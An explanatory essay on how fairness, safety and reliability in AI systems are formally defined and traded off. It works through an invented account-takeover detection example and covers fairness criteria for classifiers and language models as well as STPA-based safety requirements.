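# Formal definitions of fairness, safety and reliability in AI systems, and how to trade them off

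## Turning fairness, safety and reliability into measurable properties

Lawmakers, standards bodies and customers ask for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be fair, safe and reliable, especially systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a medical treatment or bail. These are everyday words, and two people can agree that a system must be fair but disagree about whether it is. Researchers in computer science, statistics and safety engineering have therefore defined each word mathematically, in several different ways, as a condition that a system either meets or fails. Some of these conditions contradict each other, and others can be met together but only with difficulty, so a designer has to choose among them.

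*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fairness, safety and reliability among seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST warns that working on these characteristics one at a time won't make a system trustworthy, because there are usually trade-offs between them. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to settle it depends on the values at stake in the particular use.

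### What a formal definition adds

Omer Reingold, a Stanford computer scientist who directs a research collaboration on algorithmic fairness, compares the problem to cryptography. People want an encrypted message to stay secret, "but 'secret' is English", he told Marina Krakovsky for *Formalizing Fairness* (Communications of the ACM, 2022). Cryptographers found that the word has many different formal definitions. A company that advertises a secure or fair product claims very little until somebody picks a definition. Once somebody has, an outsider can prove that the product meets it or produce a case where it doesn't. People who don't know the mathematics can argue over whether the definition, put back into plain English, is what they wanted. Researchers can also show that two definitions conflict, as they did for a pair of fairness criteria that most real risk scores cannot satisfy together.

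Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2021) gives a general form for the claim that a system has a property. In conventional software verification, engineers try to show that M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M satisfies the property P. For example, M might be a program and P the statement that it never gets stuck. If the attempt succeeds, it produces a proof that covers every input. Otherwise, it may produce a counterexample, an input on which the program violates P. For a model learned from data, Wing adds a term and writes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data for which the claim holds.

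Most claims about AI are of little use without D, the specification of the data they cover. A claim that a recruiting tool is fair should cover the applicants in the training data and future applicants who resemble them, rather than every conceivable population, and "resemble" needs a definition too. Wing acknowledges that the people who specify D are making assumptions about data they haven't seen, and that somebody has to check those assumptions by other means. She also expects that some desirable properties, such as transparency, may never get a formal definition.

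Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for nearly forty years, is much less impressed by proofs. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, she reports that across hundreds of software-related accidents, she has seen none caused by faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirements were at fault, and a proof would only have confirmed that the software met them. Verification may have more to offer for learned models, which can probably fail to meet even a good requirement because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. But for these models too, a proof is only as useful as the requirement it concerns.

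### Property, metric and requirement

People use "reliability" for a quality, for the number that measures it and for the level a contract requires. These need separate names. A property is the quality people care about. A metric measures the property as a number. A requirement sets a limit on that number under stated conditions, and it is the only one of the three that a particular system either meets or fails.

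The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Outline for Form 4*, a proposal for a standard on assessing the reliability of AI, distinguishes reliability as a property from its measure. It defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", taken from the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. The "reliability level" measures how well the system keeps running without failure over a specified period, under stated conditions. Neither definition includes a threshold, so someone still has to decide, for example, that one failure in ten thousand uses is acceptable and two are not. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and the exact values that a system must reach to human judgment.

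Suppose a bank wants its fraud system to leave honest customers alone. That goal is a property. The bank could use the share of honest login sessions that the system blocks as a metric, then set a requirement that an auditor can check: "in every calendar month, among logins by retail customers, the system blocks at most 5% of honest sessions." But the metric omits how much each block harms the customer, so a two-minute nuisance counts the same as a block that stops someone from paying the rent. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Communications of the ACM that omissions like this make him uneasy about using the word "fairness" for narrow measures at all. He would rather talk about particular technical disparities and how to remove them.

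### How the three properties differ

NIST takes its definitions of reliability and safety from the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. A safe system is one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Reliability therefore concerns the system's intended function, while safety concerns its effects on the people and things around it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to devices that override a risky controller, defines the terms more briefly, with reliability as freedom from errors and failures and safety as freedom from harm.

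ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats safety as a matter of degree. Singhal (2026) explains in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the guide considers a system safe when no intolerable risk remains. Risk depends on how likely and how severe a harm is, and society's current values determine how much risk is tolerable. A system that sometimes hurts people can therefore still be safe, if the harm is rare or mild enough. The wording in NIST's framework makes no explicit allowance for such harm, so a designer who adopts it can add one only through the "defined conditions".

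Fairness is harder to define. ISO/IEC (2021), in a technical report on bias in AI, describes it as treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and does not stem from favouritism or unjust discrimination. However, the report explicitly leaves the term undefined because its meaning varies between cultures, generations and political opinions. It does define bias, as systematically different treatment of some people, groups or objects compared with others. Such differences can be measured, but a difference alone does not establish unfairness, because any system that sorts cases into classes treats some differently from others.

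Official language on fairness also changes with politics. The web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

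Fairness, unlike safety and reliability, is formally a comparison. In *Formalizing Fairness*, Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University points out that sometimes we can only judge a person's treatment unfair by looking at how others fare. Emma Pierson of Cornell Tech illustrates an odd consequence in the same article with two imaginary medical algorithms. One is right for 40% of Black patients and 40% of White patients, and the other is right for 60% of Black patients and 80% of White patients. If fairness means a small gap in accuracy, the first algorithm is fairer even though it is less accurate for both groups. Safety and reliability requirements don't behave like this, because making a system worse for one person never helps satisfy them for another.

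Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety and reliability do not always go together. Her best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software interpreted these as a touchdown, as its requirements prescribed, and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed although no part had failed. In this case only the components were reliable, since the lander as a whole did not perform its function. Her example of a whole system that is reliable but unsafe is a chemical plant that runs for years without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

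A system can also be safe but unreliable. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes a crashed computer system as minimally reliable and maximally safe, because it does nothing useful and damages nothing. This is true only where stopping is harmless. A crashed autopilot can be dangerous, for example, and engineers who build fail-safe equipment spend much of their effort making sure that it can stop without causing harm. A human operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is also unreliable by definition, yet Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents by doing so.

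ISO/IEC gives the example of a résumé-screening program that is reliable and safe but unfair. The program favours candidates with many years of continuous service. It can do this consistently, as its designers intended, without injuring anyone, but it disadvantages people who left work to care for a relative and now want to return. Whether it counts as safe depends on the definition of harm. It is safe under NIST's wording, which covers life, health, property and the environment. Under a broader definition that included the loss of a livelihood, it would be unsafe, and part of the fairness problem would become a safety problem. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as harm before measuring anything.

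Safety also differs from fairness and reliability because it has to be assessed beyond the model itself. In Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives the example of a gun fired in an empty desert and then in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is far more dangerous in the mall. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the same reasoning to AI, treating safety as a property of the whole system of software, people and organisations, of which the model is only one component. Testing a model alone can therefore reveal a lot about its errors but rather little about the harm they do.

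### An example in numbers

In an invented example, a company runs online accounts for customers in two regions, A and B. Thieves sometimes take over accounts with stolen passwords, so an AI system checks suspicious login sessions for takeovers. It gives each of these sessions a risk score, an estimate of the probability that the session is a takeover. The example uses only four scores to keep the arithmetic easy.

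| Risk score | Sessions in A | Takeovers in A | Sessions in B | Takeovers in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 700 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 250 | 25 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 150 | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 40 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of sessions that really are takeovers: 20% in A and 10% in B. The scores are also calibrated, which means that among sessions with score s, a share s are takeovers. Of the 150 sessions in A with a score of 0.50, for instance, 75 are takeovers. This holds in each region separately, so the system has calibration within groups. Writing P(X | Y) for the probability of X among cases where Y is true, the condition is

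P(takeover | score = s, region = r) = s, for every score s and both regions r.

To act on the scores, the company has to choose a threshold. It chooses 0.50, so the system locks the account whenever a session scores 0.50 or higher. Each session then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was a takeover and whether the system locked the account.

| | A: takeover | A: innocent | B: takeover | B: innocent |
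|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 165 | 85 | 66 | 34 |
| Left open | 35 | 715 | 34 | 866 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 100 | 900 |

In A the system catches 165 takeovers, misses 35 and wrongly locks 85 sessions. In B it catches 66, misses 34 and wrongly locks 34. Most metrics in this field are ratios of counts like these, and they differ mainly in the denominator.

| Metric | Definition | Region A | Region B |
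|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | P(locked \| takeover) | 165/200 = 82.5% | 66/100 = 66% |
| False positive rate | P(locked \| innocent) | 85/800 = 10.6% | 34/900 = 3.8% |
| Precision | P(takeover \| locked) | 165/250 = 66% | 66/100 = 66% |

An employee who reviews locked accounts sees no difference between the regions, because 66 of every 100 locks are justified in both. This precision is equal because scores of 0.50 and 0.90 occur in the ratio three to two in each region. If the mix differed between regions, calibrated scores could give unequal precision. An innocent customer whose session comes under suspicion is nearly three times as likely to face a lock in A as in B. Takeover victims are worse off in B, where the system misses 34% of takeovers, compared with 17.5% in A. All of these figures describe one system with one threshold, and there are several competing answers to which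 of them a fairness requirement should equalise.

Overall accuracy, the share of sessions the system gets right, is not very useful here. It is 90.6% across the two regions, but a system that never locked anything would stop no thieves and still reach 85%, because most sessions are innocent.

The safety of the accounts depends mostly on the 69 takeovers that get through, together with whatever damage the 119 wrongful locks do. The scores meet their definition exactly, and the harm comes from the limits of what the system can tell apart, not from a malfunction. Road-vehicle engineers have a standard for this situation, ISO 21448. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal on Chinese engineering terms for safety and security, cites it for its recognition that unreasonable risk can arise without any system failure. Reliability can't be measured from one table. It would take a series of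 them, collected month after month under the conditions the company has stated, to show whether the system keeps performing like this.

The table assumes that the company knows which sessions were takeovers, which would rarely be true in practice. Engineers call the recorded answers "ground truth", but ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) notes that the term does not imply that the labels consistently match the real world. A company typically learns of a missed takeover when the customer complains. Suppose that 20 victims in B never complained, and that their sessions are among the 866 in the "innocent, left open" cell. Then B had 120 takeovers, of which the system caught 66, so the true positive rate there was 55% instead of 66%. The gap between the regions would be much wider than the one calculated from the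 company's records, and the company could not discover this from those records alone.

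## Writing a fairness requirement

The account-locking system treats regions A and B identically by one measure and very differently by others, so an auditor cannot check a requirement that it "treat both regions fairly". The company first has to make five choices, any of which can change whether the system passes: whose treatment it compares, which decision or score it examines, which recorded outcome it treats as true, which quantity must be equal, and how large a gap it will tolerate.

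### People and decisions

Under the simplest rule, the company leaves the region out of the system's inputs. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or anti-classification. Formally, the system must give the same result in any two cases that differ only in the protected attribute. An auditor can check this with only the list of inputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss the rule as ineffective because other inputs often reveal the missing one. For example, a customer's time zone or language setting could easily reveal the region.

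Leaving an attribute out can also do harm. Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime in future than men with similar criminal histories. A score that ignores sex can therefore overestimate women's risk and lead judges to treat them too harshly (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). Wisconsin uses sex-specific risk tools for this reason.

Most other fairness requirements compare groups, so the company has to name the groups and define the population it is studying. The running example covers only login sessions that already looked suspicious. If an earlier filter marks far more of group A's ordinary logins as suspicious, honest customers in A face more locks than the table shows, and comparing only suspicious sessions won't reveal this. It also matters whether the company counts sessions or customers, since ten wrongful locks might affect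 ten people or one frequent traveller.

The company then has to choose whether to compare the risk scores, the locks, or the hours that customers wait before an employee unlocks the account. Fairness in one doesn't guarantee fairness in the others.

### The outcome that counts as the truth

Many fairness criteria compare a system's decisions with what really happened, but records of what happened can be biased. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, and because of historical segregation, race affects where people live. A resident with no arrest may also have committed a crime without getting caught. If the city trains a system on these records and equalises its error rates across races, the rates will be equal for predicting arrests, but not necessarily for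 predicting crime.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and see no easy solution, because arrests and convictions are typically the only data available. Practitioners often switch to an outcome they believe is less distorted, such as arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones. The company could do better by phoning a random sample of customers whose sessions the system left open and asking whether the login was theirs.

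Such a check could reveal unreported takeovers like the 20 in B that made the system's true positive rate look too high. The system left all 20 sessions open, so correcting their records doesn't change B's lock rate of 10% or its precision of 66%. But the correction does show that the scores are miscalibrated, because 54 of the 900 sessions left open in B were takeovers and the scores predicted 34. If the company retrains the system on the uncorrected records, those 20 sessions will be labeled as legitimate, and the next version may be even worse at spotting takeovers like them.

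### Equal flag rates, equal error rates or equal meaning

The most common group criteria belong to three families. If G is the group, Y is the true outcome, R is the system's score or decision, and ⟂ means "is statistically independent of", the families are independence (R ⟂ G), separation (R ⟂ G given Y) and sufficiency (Y ⟂ G given R). For a system that either locks an account or leaves it open, each criterion requires certain rates to be equal across groups.

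| Family | Must be equal across regions | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | P(locked) | 25% | 10% |
| Separation | P(locked \| takeover) | 82.5% | 66% |
| Separation | P(locked \| innocent) | 10.6% | 3.8% |
| Sufficiency | P(takeover \| locked) | 66% | 66% |
| Sufficiency | P(takeover \| left open) | 4.7% | 3.8% |

**Independence**, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires the account system to lock the same share of sessions in each region, which it clearly does not do. To check this, the company needs to know only each session's region and whether the system locked it. The criterion is therefore attractive when people don't trust the recorded outcomes, or when they see the difference in base rates as itself a product of injustice.

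Hardt and colleagues give two reasons against demographic parity. First, it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the percentages match. The company could satisfy it by locking another 150 sessions in B at random, about 144 of them innocent. Second, it rules out a perfect system whenever base rates differ. Here, a system that locked every takeover and nothing else would lock 20% of sessions in A and 10% in B, which violates parity. *When worlds collide*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives an example of how parity can harm qualified people. Two groups have 100 people each, with 90 qualified in the first and 10 in the second. A model that selects 32 people from each group satisfies parity, but in the example it rejects 59 of the 90 qualified people in the first group and only 2 of the 10 in the second.

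**Separation**, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, requires true positive and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Takeover victims in every region should be equally likely to have their sessions locked, and innocent customers in every region should be equally likely to be locked out by mistake. A perfectly accurate system always meets this requirement, but one that works well only for the majority doesn't, so its owner has a reason to collect better data on everyone else. To check separation, the owner needs reliable records of whether each session was a takeover, including sessions the system left open, and biased records do the most damage under this definition.

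Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker form, equal opportunity, which equalises only one of the two rates. In their loan example, people who would repay should have an equal chance of getting a loan, but the criterion doesn't constrain how people who would default are treated. The choice of rate is less obvious for account locks. Equal true positive rates would protect takeover victims equally across groups, while equal false positive rates would make honest customers in each group equally likely to be locked out. The account system fails both versions, in opposite directions. Some authors use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, so a requirement should spell out the formula.

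Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness. If true risk is distributed differently in two groups, a system that estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies one threshold to all will usually produce different error rates. In the example, A has 150 sessions with a score of 0.50, half of them innocent, and B has only 60. The system treats two sessions with the same score identically, but innocent customers in A are more often in this ambiguous band. Corbett-Davies and Goel would generally keep the single threshold and improve the accuracy of the scores. Their argument is strong when the scores are good and a wrongful lock harms customers equally in both regions, but innocent customers in A would still be wrongly locked more often.

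**Sufficiency** requires a score or decision to mean the same thing in every group, so that a person acting on a score doesn't have to adjust it for the group. Calibration within groups guarantees this for scores. The Canadian office traces the idea to a 1966 report by Cleary on whether the SAT, an American admissions test, predicted college results equally well across groups.

The account scores satisfy sufficiency exactly, but the locks don't quite. The locks have equal precision in both regions, but sufficiency also requires that the same share of sessions left open be takeovers, and that share is 4.7% in A and 3.8% in B. The shares differ because the two regions have different mixes of the scores 0.02 and 0.10, and the threshold leaves sessions with either score open.

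A calibrated score can still be discriminatory. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that bases risk scores on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, may get calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. In the account example, the company could score every session in A at 0.20 and every session in B at 0.10. These scores equal the base rates, so they are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.15 would lock every session in A and none in B. Calibration is worth requiring, but only alongside evidence that the score uses the relevant information about each case.

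The company cannot simply adopt all three families, since they are generally incompatible when base rates differ.

### Differences and ratios

Two groups rarely have exactly equal rates in real data, so a requirement needs a tolerance. It can limit either the difference between the rates or their ratio, and a system can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a system wrongly locks 0.1% of legitimate sessions in one region and 0.3% in another. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points, which most people would accept. But a legitimate customer in the second region is three times as likely to be locked out, and with ten million legitimate sessions in each region, that means 30,000 wrongful locks instead of 10,000. At higher rates, the difference can look large when the ratio looks small, as with rates of 50% and 60%, which differ by ten points but have a ratio of 1.2.

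A ratio also depends on which outcome the company counts. The ratio of wrongful locks is 3, but the ratio of honest sessions left open, 99.9% to 99.7%, is about 1.002. A company that wants to pass a ratio test can count the common outcome instead of the rare one.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses one measure of each kind. Its statistical distance, D_tv, is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome, which is 0.002 for these two regions. Its alternative, D_∞, is the logarithm of the largest ratio across all outcomes, in whichever direction is larger. Here that is ln 3, or about 1.1, and a company can't improve it by choosing which outcome to count.

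When errors are rare, a limit on the difference alone is nearly worthless because almost any system will meet it. A system can fail a limit on the ratio alone over three errors against one. It is usually sensible to set both limits and require enough cases for a meaningful result. The company might write: "Among suspicious sessions of retail customers in a calendar quarter that prove to be innocent, the shares locked in A and B differ by at most 3 percentage points, and the larger share is at most 1.5 times the smaller." The current system fails both limits, with a difference of 6.8 points and a ratio of 2.8.

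The number of cases matters because chance alone can produce gaps. The gap of 16.5 points in true positive rates was measured on 200 takeovers in A and 100 in B. If we treat those as random samples, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 27 points. The company can be fairly sure that a gap exists, but not that it is larger than 10 points.

### Similar people, similar treatment

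A group criterion can hold while the system treats particular people absurdly, because it constrains only averages. Dwork and colleagues propose a condition on every pair of individuals instead, known as individual fairness. Their system M assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, written Mx, so chance may play a part in the decision. A distance d(x, y) states how different two people are for the purpose at hand. The condition is

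D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y,

where D is a measure of the gap between two distributions, such as D_tv. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and it means that treatment may not change faster than the people do. Take two sessions at a distance of 0.1. If the system locks one with probability 0.7, it must lock the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

An ordinary threshold tends to violate this requirement. If the company used finer scores, a session at 0.49 would always stay open and one at 0.51 would always be locked. The distance between those treatments is 1, the maximum, even though the sessions may be almost identical. To comply, the company would have to make the probability of a lock rise gradually with the score. Chance would then decide borderline cases, which customers might find stranger than a threshold.

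A system that treats everyone alike always satisfies the condition, even if it is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the system with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find this system. They also prove that individual fairness leads to similar outcomes for two groups only if the groups are close under the chosen distance. A and B have quite different mixes of risk, so individual fairness with a risk-based distance would not bring their lock rates together.

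Defining the distance is the hard part, and it has to be done before anyone can check the requirement. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They acknowledge that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. The company could use the difference between two people's risk scores as the distance, but then any flaw in the scores would also be a flaw in the fairness guarantee.

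### The same person in another group

All the group criteria above rely only on statistics about groups, decisions and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes, in which people might reasonably disagree about what is fair, can produce exactly the same statistics. No test based only on those statistics can then distinguish the two situations.

Kusner and colleagues bring in the causes. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership affects changing accordingly. They illustrate this with a car insurer and a small causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to an effect:

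race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

In a hypothetical example, people of one race are more likely to drive red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively or have more accidents. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars. An insurer that can't observe aggression has a reason to charge more for red cars, and safe drivers of that race would then pay more because of a preference unrelated to their driving. Removing race from the inputs doesn't help, because the insurer still uses the car's colour.

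With G for the group, X for the observed features, U for the unobserved background factors and Ŷ for the prediction, the definition is

P(Ŷ[G←g](U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ[G←g′](U) = y | X = x, G = g), for every prediction y and every other group g′.

The notation G←g′ means that the analyst sets the group to g′ in the causal model and recalculates everything downstream. Suppose a liking for red cars is X = G + U, where G is 1 for the group that prefers red and 0 for everyone else. For a driver with G = 1 and X = 3, the analyst infers that U = 2, then sets G to 0, which lowers X to 2. A price equal to X falls from 3 to 2, so it isn't counterfactually fair. A price equal to X − G stays at 2, but the insurer has to use race to cancel its effect.

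A perfectly accurate system can fail counterfactual fairness when group membership affects the real outcome. Suppose thieves target A because a phone company there makes it easy to hijack customers' numbers, so living in A causes some takeovers. A system that locked exactly the stolen accounts would satisfy equalized odds, as any perfect system does. It would not be counterfactually fair, because some victims in A would have escaped both the theft and the lock had they lived in B. Kusner and colleagues defend their stricter definition with the example of loans, where a person may default because a prejudiced employer refused to hire them. That is a reasonable ground for not holding the default against them. The argument is weak for account takeovers, because ignoring the extra risk in A would hurt the very people the definition was meant to protect. The company would need a variant of the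 definition that allows group membership to affect decisions through chosen causal paths.

Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model. The least demanding approach uses only features that group membership doesn't affect, but there may be few or none. Otherwise the analyst has to postulate hidden factors or assume exact equations. Kusner and colleagues tried both on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. The root-mean-square error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. It rose to 0.929 in a model that inferred a hidden factor called "knowledge", and to 0.918 in one that assumed exact equations. The increases in error are modest, but the fairness of the last two models depends on assumptions that Kusner and colleagues concede are generally impossible to test, even with experiments on every variable.

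### Many overlapping groups

A company that checks regions, sexes and age groups one at a time can miss unfairness where they overlap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a system that approves every Black man and every White woman but rejects every Black woman and every White man. Demographic parity holds for race and for sex, because the system approves half of each race and half of each sex.

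Requiring equality for every conceivable subgroup would be hopeless, because the people whom a system misjudges are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues instead have the designer specify a family of subgroups in advance, such as all combinations of certain attributes. For false positives, each subgroup g in the family must satisfy

P(in g and innocent) × |FPR(everyone) − FPR(g)| ≤ γ,

where FPR is the false positive rate and γ is the tolerance. The first factor gives small groups less weight, partly because their rates are hard to estimate. In the account example, innocent sessions in A make up 40% of all sessions. Their false positive rate is 3.6 points above the overall 7%, so the product is about 0.0145. The system would pass with γ = 0.02 and fail with γ = 0.01.

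Because of the weighting, a subgroup whose innocent sessions are 1% of the total could be locked every time and the system would still pass with γ = 0.01. The product would be only 0.0093. A company that worries about small minorities should add a separate limit on the gap itself for every subgroup large enough to measure.

To use the criterion, the company needs reliable outcome data, each person's protected attributes, which it may not have, and a way to search the subgroups for violations. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 groups if each group is defined by a subset of attributes that its members share. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is as hard as a standard learning problem that no known algorithm solves efficiently in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods often work anyway. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected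 attributes, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for violations and trained classifiers that roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups. An auditor who finds a violation this way has proof of it, but finding none is weaker evidence because the search may have missed one.

### Language models

Everything so far assumes a system that makes one kind of decision. A general-purpose language model drafts emails, summarises medical notes and writes code, and nobody records a true outcome for most of these tasks. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that none of the criteria can hold for such a model in general. Unawareness fails because ordinary text is full of clues about sex, origin and class. Group criteria need a target population, and a model that millions of people use for different purposes doesn't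 have one. No single distance between people or causal model suits every task. For example, a bank may want a model to ignore a customer's sex, while a doctor may need the same model to consider a patient's sex.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that this is an argument, not a theorem. Lechner and colleagues (2021) prove a related theorem for demographic parity in *Impossibility results for fair representations*. They show that no way of encoding data can guarantee that every classifier built on it will satisfy demographic parity for every population. Methods that appear to achieve this succeed because their designers had access to the data on which they would later judge fairness. So a company can't buy a "fair" model and assume that whatever it builds on top will be fair.

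The criteria become usable again once somebody specifies what the model will be used for. If the company asked a language model to decide which accounts to lock, every definition above would apply unchanged. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) accordingly defines group fairness, with a tolerance ε, for a model together with a population of prompts rather than for the model alone. Long answers are still hard to assess because the usual group criteria compare numbers. The paper's method compares the meanings of groups of answers, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

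Another popular test compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in the social group they mention. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) records a "fairness bug" if the answers differ in meaning by more than a set threshold. This is closer to a test of unawareness than of counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, because only the group changes. A real counterfactual would also change whatever group membership had influenced, such as the person's schooling or place of residence. The test is easy to run and can expose crude stereotyping, but it can also produce false alarms, because some questions about different groups deserve different answers.

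Fairness test results depend heavily on the prompts. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four demographic groups, Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted how often its answers contained stereotyped keywords. The rate exceeded 5% for every group when they asked the model to continue a story, but for no group when they asked for a human-resources memo. An auditor who used only one type of prompt could honestly report either result, depending on which type they chose. Vladimirova and colleagues want the prompts, sampling settings, scoring method and treatment of refusals disclosed for every fairness test.

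A refusal is a yes-or-no decision, so the ordinary group criteria fit it well. Refusals need particular attention because many audits discard them as missing data. If the company ran a chat assistant for customers locked out of their accounts, it could require that, in a random sample of real conversations, refusal rates for legitimate requests from A and B stay within a stated difference and ratio.

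Causal criteria need more adaptation for generative models. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) explains that a conventional model predicts one outcome from facts about a real person, while a generative model may make up the facts as well. If someone asks for a story about a female job applicant, the model makes up her education, job and salary, and a bias in her education can carry over to her job and salary. Plečko splits the resulting gap between groups into a direct effect of the protected attribute, an indirect effect through other characteristics and a part due to background factors such as age. He then works out how much the model's own assumptions at each stage contribute to the difference between this gap and the real-world one.

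*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) turns this analysis into a way of controlling what a model writes. In its example, an analyst who needs invented applicants to test an employment service wants to remove any direct effect of sex on employment and salary but keep differences that arise through education. Forcing equal salaries for men and women would erase those differences too. The method uses census data and a causal diagram to generate the applicants' characteristics with only the unwanted effects removed, and the language model then writes the text around them. The method guarantees the removal of all discriminatory effects in the adjusted population model, and only if the causal assumptions are right. The analyst still has to decide whether education is an acceptable reason for a pay gap.

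## Writing a safety requirement

A safety requirement limits the harm that a system does to anyone, so the company that runs the account-locking system must first list the harms. It must then find the states and actions that lead to those harms, state the conditions its claim covers, and set a limit.

### From harms to constraints

Safety engineers often write these requirements using Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for ways they could lose control of a system as well as for parts that might break. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, describes five steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that could be dangerous, work out why those actions might happen, and write constraints to prevent them.

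A hazard comes between the action and the loss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines it as a state of the system that leads to a loss when combined with the worst conditions in its surroundings. For example, a thief in a customer's open session is a hazard. Whether the customer loses money also depends on the account balance, which the company can't control, so the company writes its constraints about the session. Analysts write a first draft of each constraint by stating the opposite of the hazard.

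| Loss | Hazard | First version of the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a customer's money | A thief controls an open session | No thief ever controls an open session |
| A customer can't pay for something essential | An honest customer can't get into the account | Honest customers can always get in |

A system that uses only risk scores can't meet both constraints, so the company has to examine the system's actions more closely. STPA considers four ways each control action can go wrong: the system might fail to take it, take it when it shouldn't, take it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. Here, the system could leave a thief's session open, lock out an honest customer, lock the account after the money has gone, or lift a lock before anyone has checked it.

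Harm can also arise when every part works as intended, as it did with the Mars Polar Lander. Suppose the system locks an honest customer's account on a Friday evening, as designed, and the employees who review locks work only Monday to Friday, as their contracts require. The customer then spends the weekend without money. A map of the whole control structure should reveal this problem.

If the company uses a language model to help with the analysis, that tool needs checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out STPA. One hazard it identifies is that the tool might email a report before validation errors are resolved.

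### Operating conditions

A limit on harm, like a fairness claim, must state the conditions in which it applies. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose models are hard to assess because nobody has defined what they are for, which leaves too many uses and risks to manage. She borrows a solution from makers of self-driving cars, who specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators similarly certify particular aircraft designs and have no test for vehicles in general.

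Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data and money. Assessors work through the combinations. In one of her examples, they combine health, training data and race, and find that a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data underrepresent darker skin. In the account example, they might combine customers, the login page and disability, and find that people who use assistive software type in a way that resembles a bot's typing.

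Assessors then grade each hazard by severity and frequency, write safety requirements to reduce the worst risks, and grade again. The frequency grade depends on what counts as a use. In Khlaaf's example, a hazard is "occasional" if its probability is between 0.1% and 10%. The account system misses a takeover in 3.5% of suspicious sessions and wrongly locks the account in 6%, so both hazards are occasional. But if only one login in a hundred is suspicious and the company counts all logins, both rates fall below 0.1% and the hazards no longer count as occasional, although no customer is better off.

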